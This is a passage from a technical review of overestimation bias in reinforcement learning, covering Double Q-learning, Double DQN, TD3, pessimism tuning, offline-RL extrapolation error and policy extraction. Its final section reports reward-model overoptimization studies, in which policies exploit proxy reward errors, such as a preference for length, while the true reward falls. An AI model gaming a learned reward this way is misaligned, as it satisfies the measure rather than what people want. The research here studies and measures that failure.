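The method can underestimate the maximum instead. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and errors in A rank the worse one higher 20% of the time. B's value for the action ranked highest by A then averages 0.8, below the true maximum of 1. Van Hasselt proves that this average never exceeds the true maximum when both sets of estimates are unbiased, and that it falls short whenever A sometimes ranks an inferior action highest. The bias disappears if all the actions are equally good.

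The first test of Double Q-learning was a simulated roulette table, where a player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best choice is to walk away with $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With step sizes that shrank more slowly, the range was $9.58 to $9.64. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

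The values of the bets were within a few cents of one another, so the bias hardly distorted the choice between them. But walking away ends the game, so the value of walking away never includes a maximum over later estimates. A greedy policy with these values would always bet rather than walk away.

In a second test, an agent crossed a small grid, receiving −12 or +10 at random on each step and 5 at the goal. Double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36. As in Weaver and Baxter's backgammon experiments, the size of the value error was a poor indicator of how good the policy was.

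### Measurements on Atari games

These early tests used tables or small function approximators, and some had very random rewards. A large neural network in a predictable environment might have errors too small to matter. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) examined this possibility in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, using DQN, a deep Q-network that had reached human-level scores on many Atari games.

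They first proved that the bias doesn't require independent errors. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). With five actions and a typical error of 0.1, that is at least 0.05. They also fitted polynomials to noise-free values at a limited number of points. The maximum over ten of these curves was still too high almost everywhere, because each curve was wrong in different places between the points.

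DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, called the target network, which supplies the values for the training targets and stays fixed for thousands of steps at a time. Double DQN uses the current network to select the next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. This requires no extra network, but it only partly separates selection from evaluation because the two networks are closely related.

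To measure the bias, the researchers averaged the network's value estimates over 125,000 steps of play at regular points in training. They then ran the best policy from each training run and computed the discounted rewards it collected. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, though by very different amounts. In the six games they show in detail, Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual returns.

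In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's value estimates grew to extreme values, and its scores fell as the estimates grew. Double DQN was much more stable in both games. Over all 49 games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. When each game began from a position in a human expert's play, the median was 47.5% with DQN and 88.4% with Double DQN.

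Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that overestimation made DQN's policies worse. They measured both the overestimation and the improvement in scores from changing only the training target, but they inferred the causal link between the two. Some other instability could have both lowered the scores and raised the estimates, although Double DQN's stability in the same games makes overestimation a plausible cause.

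In the five-minute test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18 and the same in one. The score on Road Runner rose from 233% with DQN to 617% with Double DQN, but the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. DQN played Pong almost perfectly while slightly overestimating its values. The bias was present in every game, so we can't predict from its presence alone whether a policy will be poor.

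### When an actor climbs the critic's errors

In DDPG, the actor follows the critic's gradient instead of taking an explicit maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) show in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that this produces the same upward bias.

In the earlier example, where action a had a true value of −a², an error of 0.1a moved the greedy choice from 0 to 0.05. The error is zero at the best action, and the errors on either side of it cancel out. But at the action the actor chooses, the error is +0.005, so the critic overestimates that action's value.

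The general proof compares the policies produced by two small updates to the actor, one following the critic's gradient and one following the true gradient. The first policy has the higher estimated value, and the second has the higher true value. If the critic's average estimate for the second policy is not below that policy's true value, then its average estimate for the first policy cannot be below the first policy's true value either. The next round of training uses the inflated estimate in its targets, which can raise the estimate for a bad action and move the actor further toward it.

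Fujimoto and colleagues measured the upward bias on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that followed the current policy. DDPG clearly overestimated the return on both robots. The Double DQN correction hardly helped, because the actor changed slowly, so the current and older networks gave nearly the same values. Training two separate actor–critic pairs, as in the original Double Q-learning, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

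Their solution is clipped double Q-learning, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target for both:

target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′))

If both critics are right on average, the lower of their two estimates is too low on average. With independent errors distributed uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, it averages 0.033 below the true value. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation much less harmful than overestimation, because the actor learns to choose overrated actions and avoid underrated ones, so low estimates spread less through training. However, the actor may also learn to avoid a good action that the critics underrate.

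The full algorithm, TD3, also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, and it adds a little noise to the action in each target so that the target doesn't depend on a narrow peak in the critic's value estimates. TD3 scored 4,372 on the four-legged Ant, compared with 889 for a retuned DDPG, and 3,564 on Hopper, compared with 1,860.

To see what the clipping contributed, the researchers kept TD3's other changes and varied only how the critic's targets handled overestimation. These are the average returns near the end of training, over ten runs:

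| Task | No correction | Double DQN method | Two actor–critic pairs | Clipped double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,793 | 10,307 | 9,434 | 9,533 |
| Hopper | 1,837 | 2,156 | 1,774 | 3,305 |
| Walker2d | 2,579 | 3,117 | 3,100 | 4,565 |
| Ant | 850 | 1,092 | 2,446 | 4,185 |

On Ant, the scores rise from left to right, as expected if stronger correction made better policies. On HalfCheetah, clipping made no improvement. On Hopper, the two-pair method reduced the measured bias more than the Double DQN method but scored lower, while clipping reduced the bias further and scored much higher.

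A separate experiment on Hopper provides better evidence for the feedback between actor and critic. The researchers varied how quickly the target network followed the current one. When they held the policy fixed, the value estimates settled to similar levels at every speed, but when the actor kept learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge. This shows that a learning policy can amplify value errors, but the experiment did not measure how much of a typical robot's lost performance comes from overestimation.

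### Does reducing the bias make the policy better?

By the early 2020s, clipped double Q-learning was a standard part of actor–critic algorithms. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested whether it was still worth using alongside other improvements. They started from the algorithm SAC and combined three kinds of change:

- corrections to the critic's targets, including clipped double Q-learning
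- general methods for stabilizing neural networks, such as layer normalization, which keeps the activations in each layer on a similar scale
- methods for keeping a network able to learn, such as periodically resetting all its weights

Four options of each kind, including no change, gave 64 designs. The researchers trained each design ten times on each of 14 simulated tasks, at two rates of updates per step of experience. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control suite and mostly involved moving a simulated body. The other seven came from MetaWorld, where a robot arm manipulates objects.

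The bias was estimated by comparing the critic's values with Monte Carlo values. Layer normalization and spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can magnify its input, reduced overestimation more than corrections designed to reduce it. In designs that already included a general stabilizing method or resets, adding a correction to the critic's targets tended to lower performance. Clipped double Q-learning often helped with locomotion but substantially lowered performance on the MetaWorld tasks.

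This suggests that much of the overestimation in earlier experiments came from unstable training. A value network that extrapolates wildly can greatly overestimate some actions, and the actor learns to choose them. Stabilizing the network removes many of these errors, and lowering the targets as well can then push accurate estimates too low.

On both task suites, overestimation correlated more strongly with return across all the training runs than any other measurement did, and the correlation was negative. But this doesn't establish that overestimation lowered the returns. When a policy fails for an unrelated reason, its return falls before the value estimate does, which increases the measured overestimation. The methods that reduced the bias also changed other things, including the size of the critic's gradients and the number of neurons that had stopped responding.

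The pattern also did not hold on two sets of tasks. On the hardest tasks, in which a simulated dog trots or runs, overestimation was highest, but the size of the critic's gradient predicted return better than overestimation did. The researchers suggest that overestimation predicts performance well only after training has overcome more basic problems. On most MetaWorld tasks, the successful runs formed two groups, one overestimating and the other underestimating by similar amounts.

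*Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) tests Deep Double Q-learning, a more complete version of the 2010 method, on Atari games. Unlike Double DQN, it trains two value functions, each of which supplies values for the other's targets. Depending on the version, the two functions are separate networks or share most of a network and have separate output layers.

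On 57 games, both versions overestimated less than Double DQN and scored better overall. The version with separate networks reduced overestimation the most and usually underestimated. But the shared-network version had the better median score and avoided some of the severe failures that the other version had in games such as Venture and Tennis.

Reducing the bias further did not improve scores overall. On a subset of 11 games, the researchers gave each value function its own store of experience, so the two never trained on the same step. This reduced overestimation again, but the shared-network version scored about as well as before, and the separate-network version did much worse in every game except Double Dunk. In another test, separate networks with twice as many updates diverged downwards in Battle Zone, so runaway estimates can be too low as well as too high.

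Nagarajan and colleagues say that their results do not show that less overestimation causes better performance. Their comparisons suggest why the relationship is weak. Making the two value functions more independent removes the bias that comes from choosing and scoring actions with the same errors, but it also lets the two functions' estimates grow further apart, and training becomes less stable. A lower average bias can therefore come with larger errors of other kinds.

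Most of these experiments also report only the average gap between estimates and returns. That average does not distinguish overestimating every action equally, which is harmless, from errors that change which action ranks highest.

### How much pessimism is enough

The harm that clipping did on some tasks raises the question of whether a fixed amount of pessimism can suit every task. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2025), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, treat the amount as adjustable. With several critics, the value in the target becomes

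pessimistic value = average of the critics − β × their standard deviation

Here β sets the level of pessimism, not the strength of a KL penalty. With two critics and β = 1, the formula gives the lower of the two estimates, so TD3's rule is a special case. If the critics estimate 10 and 6, their average is 8 and their standard deviation is 2, so the target uses 8 at β = 0, 7 at β = 0.5 and 6 at β = 1.

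Full pessimism corrects the average estimate exactly if the true value is 6, but triples the error if the true value is 9, because the average is then already too low. The best β therefore depends on the direction and size of the critics' error, which can change during training. In the paper's tests, a pessimistic algorithm did much better than an optimistic one on Humanoid and much worse on Hopper. Clipping had nearly doubled TD3's score on a different Hopper task, so opposite settings can work best even for the same type of robot.

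The paper's method, Validation Pessimism Learning, sets aside a small share of the program's experience that the actor and critics never train on. The program adjusts β to reduce the critics' prediction error on these unseen steps. Measuring the error on the steps used for training would underestimate it, because the critics have already trained to match those targets.

The researchers compared this with several other ways of setting β on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite and MetaWorld, with ten runs per task. All the algorithms used the same network designs and shared settings. The new method scored 48% higher than the baseline with fixed pessimism with two updates per step of experience, and 27% higher with 16. It also had the smallest measured value error of the methods tested.

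Holding back data slowed learning at first. In a test on four tasks, programs that held back data without using it to adjust β eventually caught up with the baseline, unless they held back half. When the method used the held-back data to adjust β, it more than made up for the loss at every share below half.

Because the algorithms were so similar, this is stronger evidence that the level of pessimism affects the policy than a correlation across unrelated designs would be. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the average bias, because changing β also changes the value of uncertain actions relative to familiar ones, which affects what the actor tries and what data it collects. The method also assumes that the critics' average is correct for actions already in the stored experience. If the critics are wrong there too, held-out experience will not reveal the whole error.

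### When overestimation helps exploration

Inflated values can be useful while a program is still exploring. If it overrates an action it has hardly tried, it will try the action and may find that it is good. If the action is bad, the resulting data can correct the estimate. A program that learns from a fixed dataset cannot collect this new data, so pessimism is more important there.

Exploration methods often deliberately add a bonus to the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, and the bonus shrinks as the program gains experience with them. Van Hasselt points out, however, that Q-learning can overestimate the values of actions it has tried many times, because it takes a maximum over noisy estimates. In the roulette experiment, its estimate for every bet was still far above the true value after 100,000 updates.

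Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, try to gain the advantages of a maximum early in training without its later bias. They first tested this with a small actor-critic program on a five-state problem. When the critic's target used the best next action, as in Q-learning, its estimates reached the optimal values sooner. When it used the policy's own next action, as in SARSA, the estimates could improve only after the policy had improved. With random noise in the estimates, the Q-learning version settled above the correct values, while the noise had little effect on the SARSA version. Shifting gradually from the first target to the second gave fast learning with little final bias.

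For continuous actions, the researchers used the same weighted squared error as implicit Q-learning. They steadily lowered its parameter τ from close to 1, which gives an estimate near the maximum, to 0.5, which gives the plain average. On ten locomotion tasks, this raised TD3's average score after three million steps from 493 to 740, and SAC's from 658 to 746.

These gains show that a target closer to the maximum can help early in training, despite its upward bias. Omura and colleagues suggest that the bias helps by encouraging exploration. However, the early targets also let the critic learn the value of better actions before the actor has learned to choose them, as in the five-state problem. The higher scores alone don't show whether the gains come from this faster learning, from overestimation, or from both.

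## Experiments on fixed datasets: turning a flawed critic into a policy

With a fixed dataset, no new experience corrects the critic's errors, so the policy keeps acting on them. This makes fixed datasets useful for studying value errors. Researchers can train one critic, freeze it and derive several policies from it using different extraction methods, so that any difference between the policies comes from the method.

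### Values for actions nobody tried

In the left-or-right example, suppose s₂ also offered the action "wait", which gives no reward and never appears in the dataset. The critic network still assigns waiting a value, say 8. The Q-learning target for going right is then 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, which is higher than the 9 from "left, up". Trying "wait" once would reveal the error, but the dataset is fixed, so the greedy policy goes right, waits and collects 2 instead of 9.

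In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values a critic gives to state-action pairs missing from the data. Value estimates for rare pairs can also be inaccurate, because training gives most weight to pairs that are common in the dataset, which may differ from those the new policy produces.

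They trained DDPG, whose actor follows the critic's gradient, on three fixed datasets for the simulated one-legged Hopper:

- A million steps from another DDPG program's whole training run, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data varied.
- The experience of a second DDPG program that was learning at the same time, so that both programs trained on the same data.
- A million steps from an expert policy.

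DDPG did much worse than the program that had collected the data in all three tests, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second test is the most surprising, because both programs used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one learned well. Expert data didn't help either, because the actor soon moved away from the expert's actions towards others that the critic overrated, and the dataset contained few examples of what those other actions lead to.

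The problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing methods on Atari games, using data from a single policy for each game. The methods did worse than the policy that supplied the data, and the algorithms with the best scores also had stable value estimates.

### A passive learner on another program's data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) developed the shared-data test into a method they call tandem learning. Two Double DQN programs learn an Atari game from the same batches of experience in the same order. The active program generates all the data by playing the game. The passive one starts from different random weights and plays only when the researchers test it.

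Across 57 games, the passive program generally failed to learn what the active one had learned. The two networks gave similar values to the moves that the active program usually made, but their values for other moves differed more. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued moves differed in more than 75% of states, on average.

Overestimation explains little of the passive network's poor play. The network strongly overestimated some values in about 12 of the 57 games. On four games, the researchers computed its training targets from the active network's values instead of its own. This removed the overestimation relative to the active network, but the passive network still played badly in all but the easiest games.

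In a harder test, they copied a trained program, froze the original and trained the copy on data the original then generated. The copy started out as skilled as the original, but its play soon collapsed in most of the games. Its play also collapsed when it learned only to predict the returns that followed each move, with no maximum and no bootstrapping. The copy's values were accurate for the frozen program's usual moves but poor for the moves that program rarely made.

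The passive program came closer to the active one when the active one made more random moves, which gave the data better coverage of the alternatives. Extra training on the same data made the passive program worse. Training on data from its own play helped most. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the training data came from that play, and disappeared at 50%.

Ostrovski and colleagues also tried distillation, training the passive network to copy the active network's values directly. This gave it a target for every move, including the rare ones. The gap became much smaller and closed in some games, but not all. Even a copy with small errors can drift into states that the original seldom visited, where the copy has had little training.

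### Containing the error

One remedy is to lower the values of actions outside the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

c × [log Σₐ e^Q(s,a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The sum runs over the possible actions, or a sample of them if they are continuous, and c sets the penalty's strength. At s₂, with estimates of 1 for the recorded action and 8 for waiting, the penalty is about 7c. Training reduces it mostly by lowering the estimate for waiting, because its term dominates the sum. The Bellman loss keeps the recorded action's estimate near its target, but no term in the loss opposes lowering the estimate for waiting.

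In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied c on a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. They measured the share of the policy's actions that fell outside a region containing 95% of the actions of a policy trained purely by imitation. This share was lowest at c = 2, but the success rate peaked at c = 10 and then fell. They suggest that a very strong penalty flattens the critic's estimates until they no longer distinguish good recorded actions from ordinary ones.

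Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids unseen actions, but it undervalues good actions that are rare in the data. At s₁, with τ = 0.9, its estimate is 9 when half of the recorded actions are "up" and 5 when only a tenth are, although the best achievable value is 10 in both cases. Over a long task, this underestimation can repeat at many steps.

Other methods leave the critic unchanged and keep the policy near the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the dataset, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. In all their tests, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, and BCQ did much better than the expert.

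A limit on the KL divergence has a similar purpose. Dong and colleagues tested their adaptive penalty on 50 simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark. Policies trained with it on fixed data succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 46% for the best alternative. The best limit varied with the task.

### One critic, three policies

Suppose the recorded actions at some state are 0 and 1, equally often, and the critic estimates the value of action a as 2a. Three extraction methods then do quite different things with the same critic:

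- Weighted imitation gives action 1 a weight about 7.4 times that of action 0 (at α = 1). A policy that outputs a single number settles on the weighted average, 0.88. However large α becomes, the average never exceeds 1.
- Following the critic's gradient with an imitation term leads to 0.5 + 2/α, if the policy is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Here a larger α means more imitation. The result is 0.7 at α = 10 and 2.5 at α = 1, far outside the data.
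- Best-of-N selection from a perfect imitator picks action 1 almost always at N = 10, and never anything higher.

Only the gradient method finds the better actions if the true value keeps rising beyond 1, but it is also the only method harmed by the critic's mistake if the true value falls there.

The 2024 study by Park and colleagues compared these methods on eight simulated robot environments, each with two kinds of critic. The researchers trained each critic without a policy, then extracted policies from it in all three ways. They varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy separately, and arranged the results of 15,488 training runs in grids they call data-scaling matrices. The likely bottleneck is the critic if performance rises mainly with the critic's data, and extraction if it rises mainly with the policy's data.

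These are the average scores over each grid for the IQL critics. Scores are comparable within a row but not between rows:

| Environment | Weighted imitation | Gradient with imitation | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Ant robot in a maze, fixed goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
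| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Walker, data from a half-trained policy | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| Robot arm controlled from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Counting near-ties as equal, the gradient method did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 settings, including one where both scored 0. For the walker with exploratory data, switching the extraction method nearly doubled the score, while replacing IQL with a simpler SARSA critic changed it by only a few points. The critic mattered most for the ant with a fixed goal, where every extraction method scored 0 with the SARSA critic.

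Park and colleagues give three reasons why weighted imitation is weak. First, it can't move beyond the range of recorded actions, as in the example above. Second, exponential weights can let a few samples dominate. A sample with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so the policy may overfit to a handful of actions. Third, every weight is positive, so training pushes up the probability of bad recorded actions as well as good ones. If each state appears only once in the data, a flexible policy can memorize all the recorded actions, good and bad.

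They also found that policies often failed in states that the data didn't cover. In one set of experiments, they let trained policies keep learning from new experience and compared the policies' actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the policies hardly improved on states from the dataset but came closer to the expert in the states they visited themselves. Closeness to the expert in those visited states also tracked performance best, though it can be misleading when several different actions are equally good.

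The critic often contained useful information about these unfamiliar states that the policy had not learned. Nudging each action along the frozen critic's gradient at test time improved performance on many tasks without further training. Distilling a critic into a policy can therefore add errors that a more accurate critic would not remove.

Park and colleagues conclude that value learning is often not the main bottleneck. Their evidence that extraction matters is strong, because they compared extraction methods on the same critics. But the grids don't measure how wrong the critics were. If a critic's error stays the same however much data it receives, adding data won't improve the policy, so the critic will look harmless in the grid even if its error harms the policy.

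### Imitating first and choosing later

Lin and colleagues concluded that a different extraction method works best. They trained an actor only to imitate the data, then used the critic to choose among N of the actor's actions at test time. With an IQL critic, this method averaged a 68.49% success rate across 30 OGBench tasks, compared with 47.89% for an actor trained on the critic's scores.

They argue that training the actor on those scores creates the same kind of feedback loop between actor and critic as in the TD3 experiments. To test whether actors drift away from the data, they trained three on a task in which a four-legged robot pushes a ball to a goal. The share of actions outside the imitator's 95% region was 6.8% for pure imitation, 31.3% for weighted regression and 16.8% for the gradient method. The critics also tended to rate actions outside the region more highly.

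An action can lie outside the region and still appear in the data, so these percentages don't show that the actors chose actions absent from the data. The region describes what the imitator usually does, after the researchers reduced each action to two dimensions. If a good action made up 3% of the data and lay outside the region, a policy that always chose it would score 100% on this measure. The measurements also come from only one environment, and nobody checked whether the actions outside the region had lower true values.

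A feedback loop also can't explain the gain with IQL, because an IQL critic learns only from recorded actions. The critic is the same whether the actor imitates the data or follows the critic, so the gain must come from how the policy uses it.

Further tests with IQL critics support this. The table gives success rates in percent, as N increases, on a puzzle environment and the two-cube environment:

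| N | Puzzle, imitating actor | Puzzle, critic-trained actor | Two cubes, imitating actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 63.6 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 77.1 |
| 8 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 69.3 |
| 16 | 78.2 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |

Using the critic at test time to choose among several actions more than doubled the critic-trained actor's success rate on the puzzle. Its best result, 71.6%, is close to the imitating actor's 78.2%, given how much the results varied between runs. Most of the improvement on this puzzle therefore came from choosing actions this way, and less from keeping the critic out of the actor's training.

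On the two-cube task, picking one of 32 candidate actions at random succeeded 6.7% of the time, so the critic's ranking clearly helped. But success with the critic fell from 77.1% with 4 candidates to 62.4% with 32. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the critic overrating actions outside the data, although ranking errors among actions in the data would have the same effect.

### Why the two studies disagree

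Both studies found that a better extraction method can greatly improve the policy without improving the critic. They disagree about which method to use, and several differences in how they were designed could explain why.

Park and colleagues used bell-curve policies, even to generate the candidates for best-of-N selection. Suppose the data show a robot passing an obstacle on both the left and the right. A bell curve fitted to these data is centred on the obstacle, so many of its candidates steer the robot into it. Lin and colleagues used flow models, which turn random noise into actions in several steps and can represent both routes. Imitating the data with a flow model therefore produces much better candidates.

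The datasets also differ. The gradient method had its largest advantage on data from purely exploratory programs, where the best actions may lie beyond most of the recorded ones. OGBench data come from scripted policies that already make useful movements, so a policy gains less by departing from the recorded actions.

Tuning probably matters too. Park and colleagues tried N = 1, 16 and 64, which would have missed the peak at N = 4 on the two-cube task. They also tuned the gradient method separately for every cell of the grid. Lin and colleagues chose N for each task from six values, based on the same five-run average that they report, but used one setting per environment for the critic-trained actors. This favours best-of-N selection and makes its 68.49% somewhat optimistic. For three of the five tasks in one maze, the chosen N was 1, so ignoring the critic worked best.

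Best-of-N selection also did not give the best results everywhere. In that same maze, choosing among imitated actions succeeded at most 49% of the time, while an actor trained on a different kind of critic succeeded 88% of the time. That critic learns by contrasting goals that a program reached with random ones.

### Small errors over long horizons

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) found tasks where value learning is a serious bottleneck, a year after much of the same team had argued that it often is not. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, they trained standard methods on four difficult robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps per task. Performance often levelled off far below 100%, and every standard method failed completely at a task with eight cubes. Making one method's networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

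They suspected that errors were accumulating through bootstrapping. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact formula for this along a fixed path with γ = 1. Let eₜ be the gap between the estimate at step t and its one-step target, Q(sₜ,aₜ) − rₜ − Q(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁). If the critic knows the value of the final state, then

error at step t = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_(H−1)

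where H is the length of the path. All the estimates in between cancel out. If every estimate on a 1,000-step path is 0.01 above its target, the mean squared training loss is only 0.0001, but the first estimate is too high by 10. If the gaps have random signs, the first estimate is typically off by about 0.3.

The 2025 study tested this on a simulated combination lock. In each of H states, one action advances to the next state and the other sends the program back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the program reaches the end. The researchers compared ordinary one-step targets with 64-step targets, which add up 64 recorded rewards before relying on the critic's estimate. The two critics had similar training errors, but the one-step critic's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors also grew with distance from the end, and its performance fell faster as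 the lock became longer.

The lock is especially hard for a greedy policy because the critic's errors are largest near the start, where the action gap is smallest. A wrong action at the first state wastes just one step, so the gap there is 1, even when the state's value is around −4,000. The gap is larger at later states, because a mistake there throws away more progress.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test and found that the one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold as the lock went from 512 to 4,096 states. If the one-step gaps had stayed the same size, their accumulation over a lock eight times as long would have multiplied the error by about eight at most. The network must therefore have matched its own targets less well on the longer locks.

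On the four robot tasks, Park and colleagues changed one method to use multi-step targets and kept its networks and objectives otherwise the same. This substantially improved many of the results, which is good evidence that the critic had been limiting the policy. But long tasks are hard to imitate as well as to evaluate. Splitting the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that reaches them also helped on some tasks, even without a critic.

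Combining both ideas, as SHARSA does, worked best. SHARSA uses imitation to propose several intermediate goals, chooses the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates the actions that lead to it. Its basic and extended versions were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though they did not master them.

Multi-step targets have their own error because they include the effects of mistakes in the recorded steps, even if the policy would not repeat them. On the combination lock, 64-step targets failed once the researchers added wrong actions to the data. Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several imitated actions. In their robot experiments, 77% of the targets covered only one step, so the method's advantage came from choosing which targets to extend.

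After a million steps of new experience, the paper's critic improved the results of two other extraction methods on all four tasks tested. In a giant maze, one method's success rate rose from 28% with its original critic to 90% with the new one. With fixed data alone, the same method had scored 1% with its original critic and 0% with the new one. Over six environments, the paper's own method averaged 40% before the new experience and 74% after it, compared with 34% and 62% for the closest competitor. A better critic clearly helped, but much of the benefit appeared only once the program could test its policy.

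### When new experience arrives

New experience can correct a critic, but the policy may get worse first. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) took agents trained on fixed data and continued training them with a standard online algorithm. Agents first trained with IQL or versions of CQL often immediately lost much of their performance, even though half of each training batch came from the original data. In two environments, the drop occurred even when the dataset was large enough to learn an optimal policy from.

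The usual explanation for the sudden drop in performance is that the policy tries unfamiliar actions and follows the critic's errors before the new data can correct them. De Lara and Shkurti propose that the network's parameters must also cross a region of bad policies to reach the better ones. They tested policies at points on a straight line between the parameters before and after online training. On tasks with a sudden drop, the policies in between were usually worse than the one at the start. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because training need not follow a straight line.

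The paper's own method changes the critic so that its estimates slope back towards the recorded actions. On all six tasks, the resulting policies continued learning without an initial drop in performance. Training also used a different optimizer, so the critic may not account for the whole improvement. The two explanations for the drop are compatible, since a critic with misleading slopes could push the policy through the bad region.

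## Experiments with reward models whose errors can be measured

The experiments on fixed datasets showed what a policy does with a flawed critic, but most didn't measure the critic's error. Reward-model studies can measure the learned reward's error because the researchers decide what counts as the true reward. They optimize a policy against a learned score, then check for overoptimization by grading the policy's behaviour with something it never trains on, such as a much larger reward model, the state of a simulator or an answer key.

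### A large reward model in place of people

Human judgments are too expensive for experiments that need thousands of measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using best-of-N selection or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

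The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold curves well:

- best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold reward is set to 0. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N reaches its highest gold reward, 1, at d = 2. This takes about 147 candidates, because best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N. At d = 4, which takes about 24 million candidates, the gold reward is back to 0. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

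Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, so increasing the size mainly lowered β, which delayed the peak in gold reward. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results substantially, whereas training on the same ones four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

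In these experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-N for the same gain in reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

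Independent noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the error has half the variance of the true reward, then two-thirds of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. The gold reward would therefore rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of its training data but not of very long answers.

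One example also shows the limits of a synthetic gold standard. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters chose the correct answer, "A sponge", from 10 candidates, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 candidates it chose an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it chose an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

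The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment. It had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so they may have shared some errors. A shared error raises both scores and doesn't show up as overoptimization, so the problem could look smaller than it would with real people. The setup also leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what they want.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

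Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Xue (2025), in *PIRA*, reproduced the rise and fall with newer models, using a proxy of 1.5 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion.

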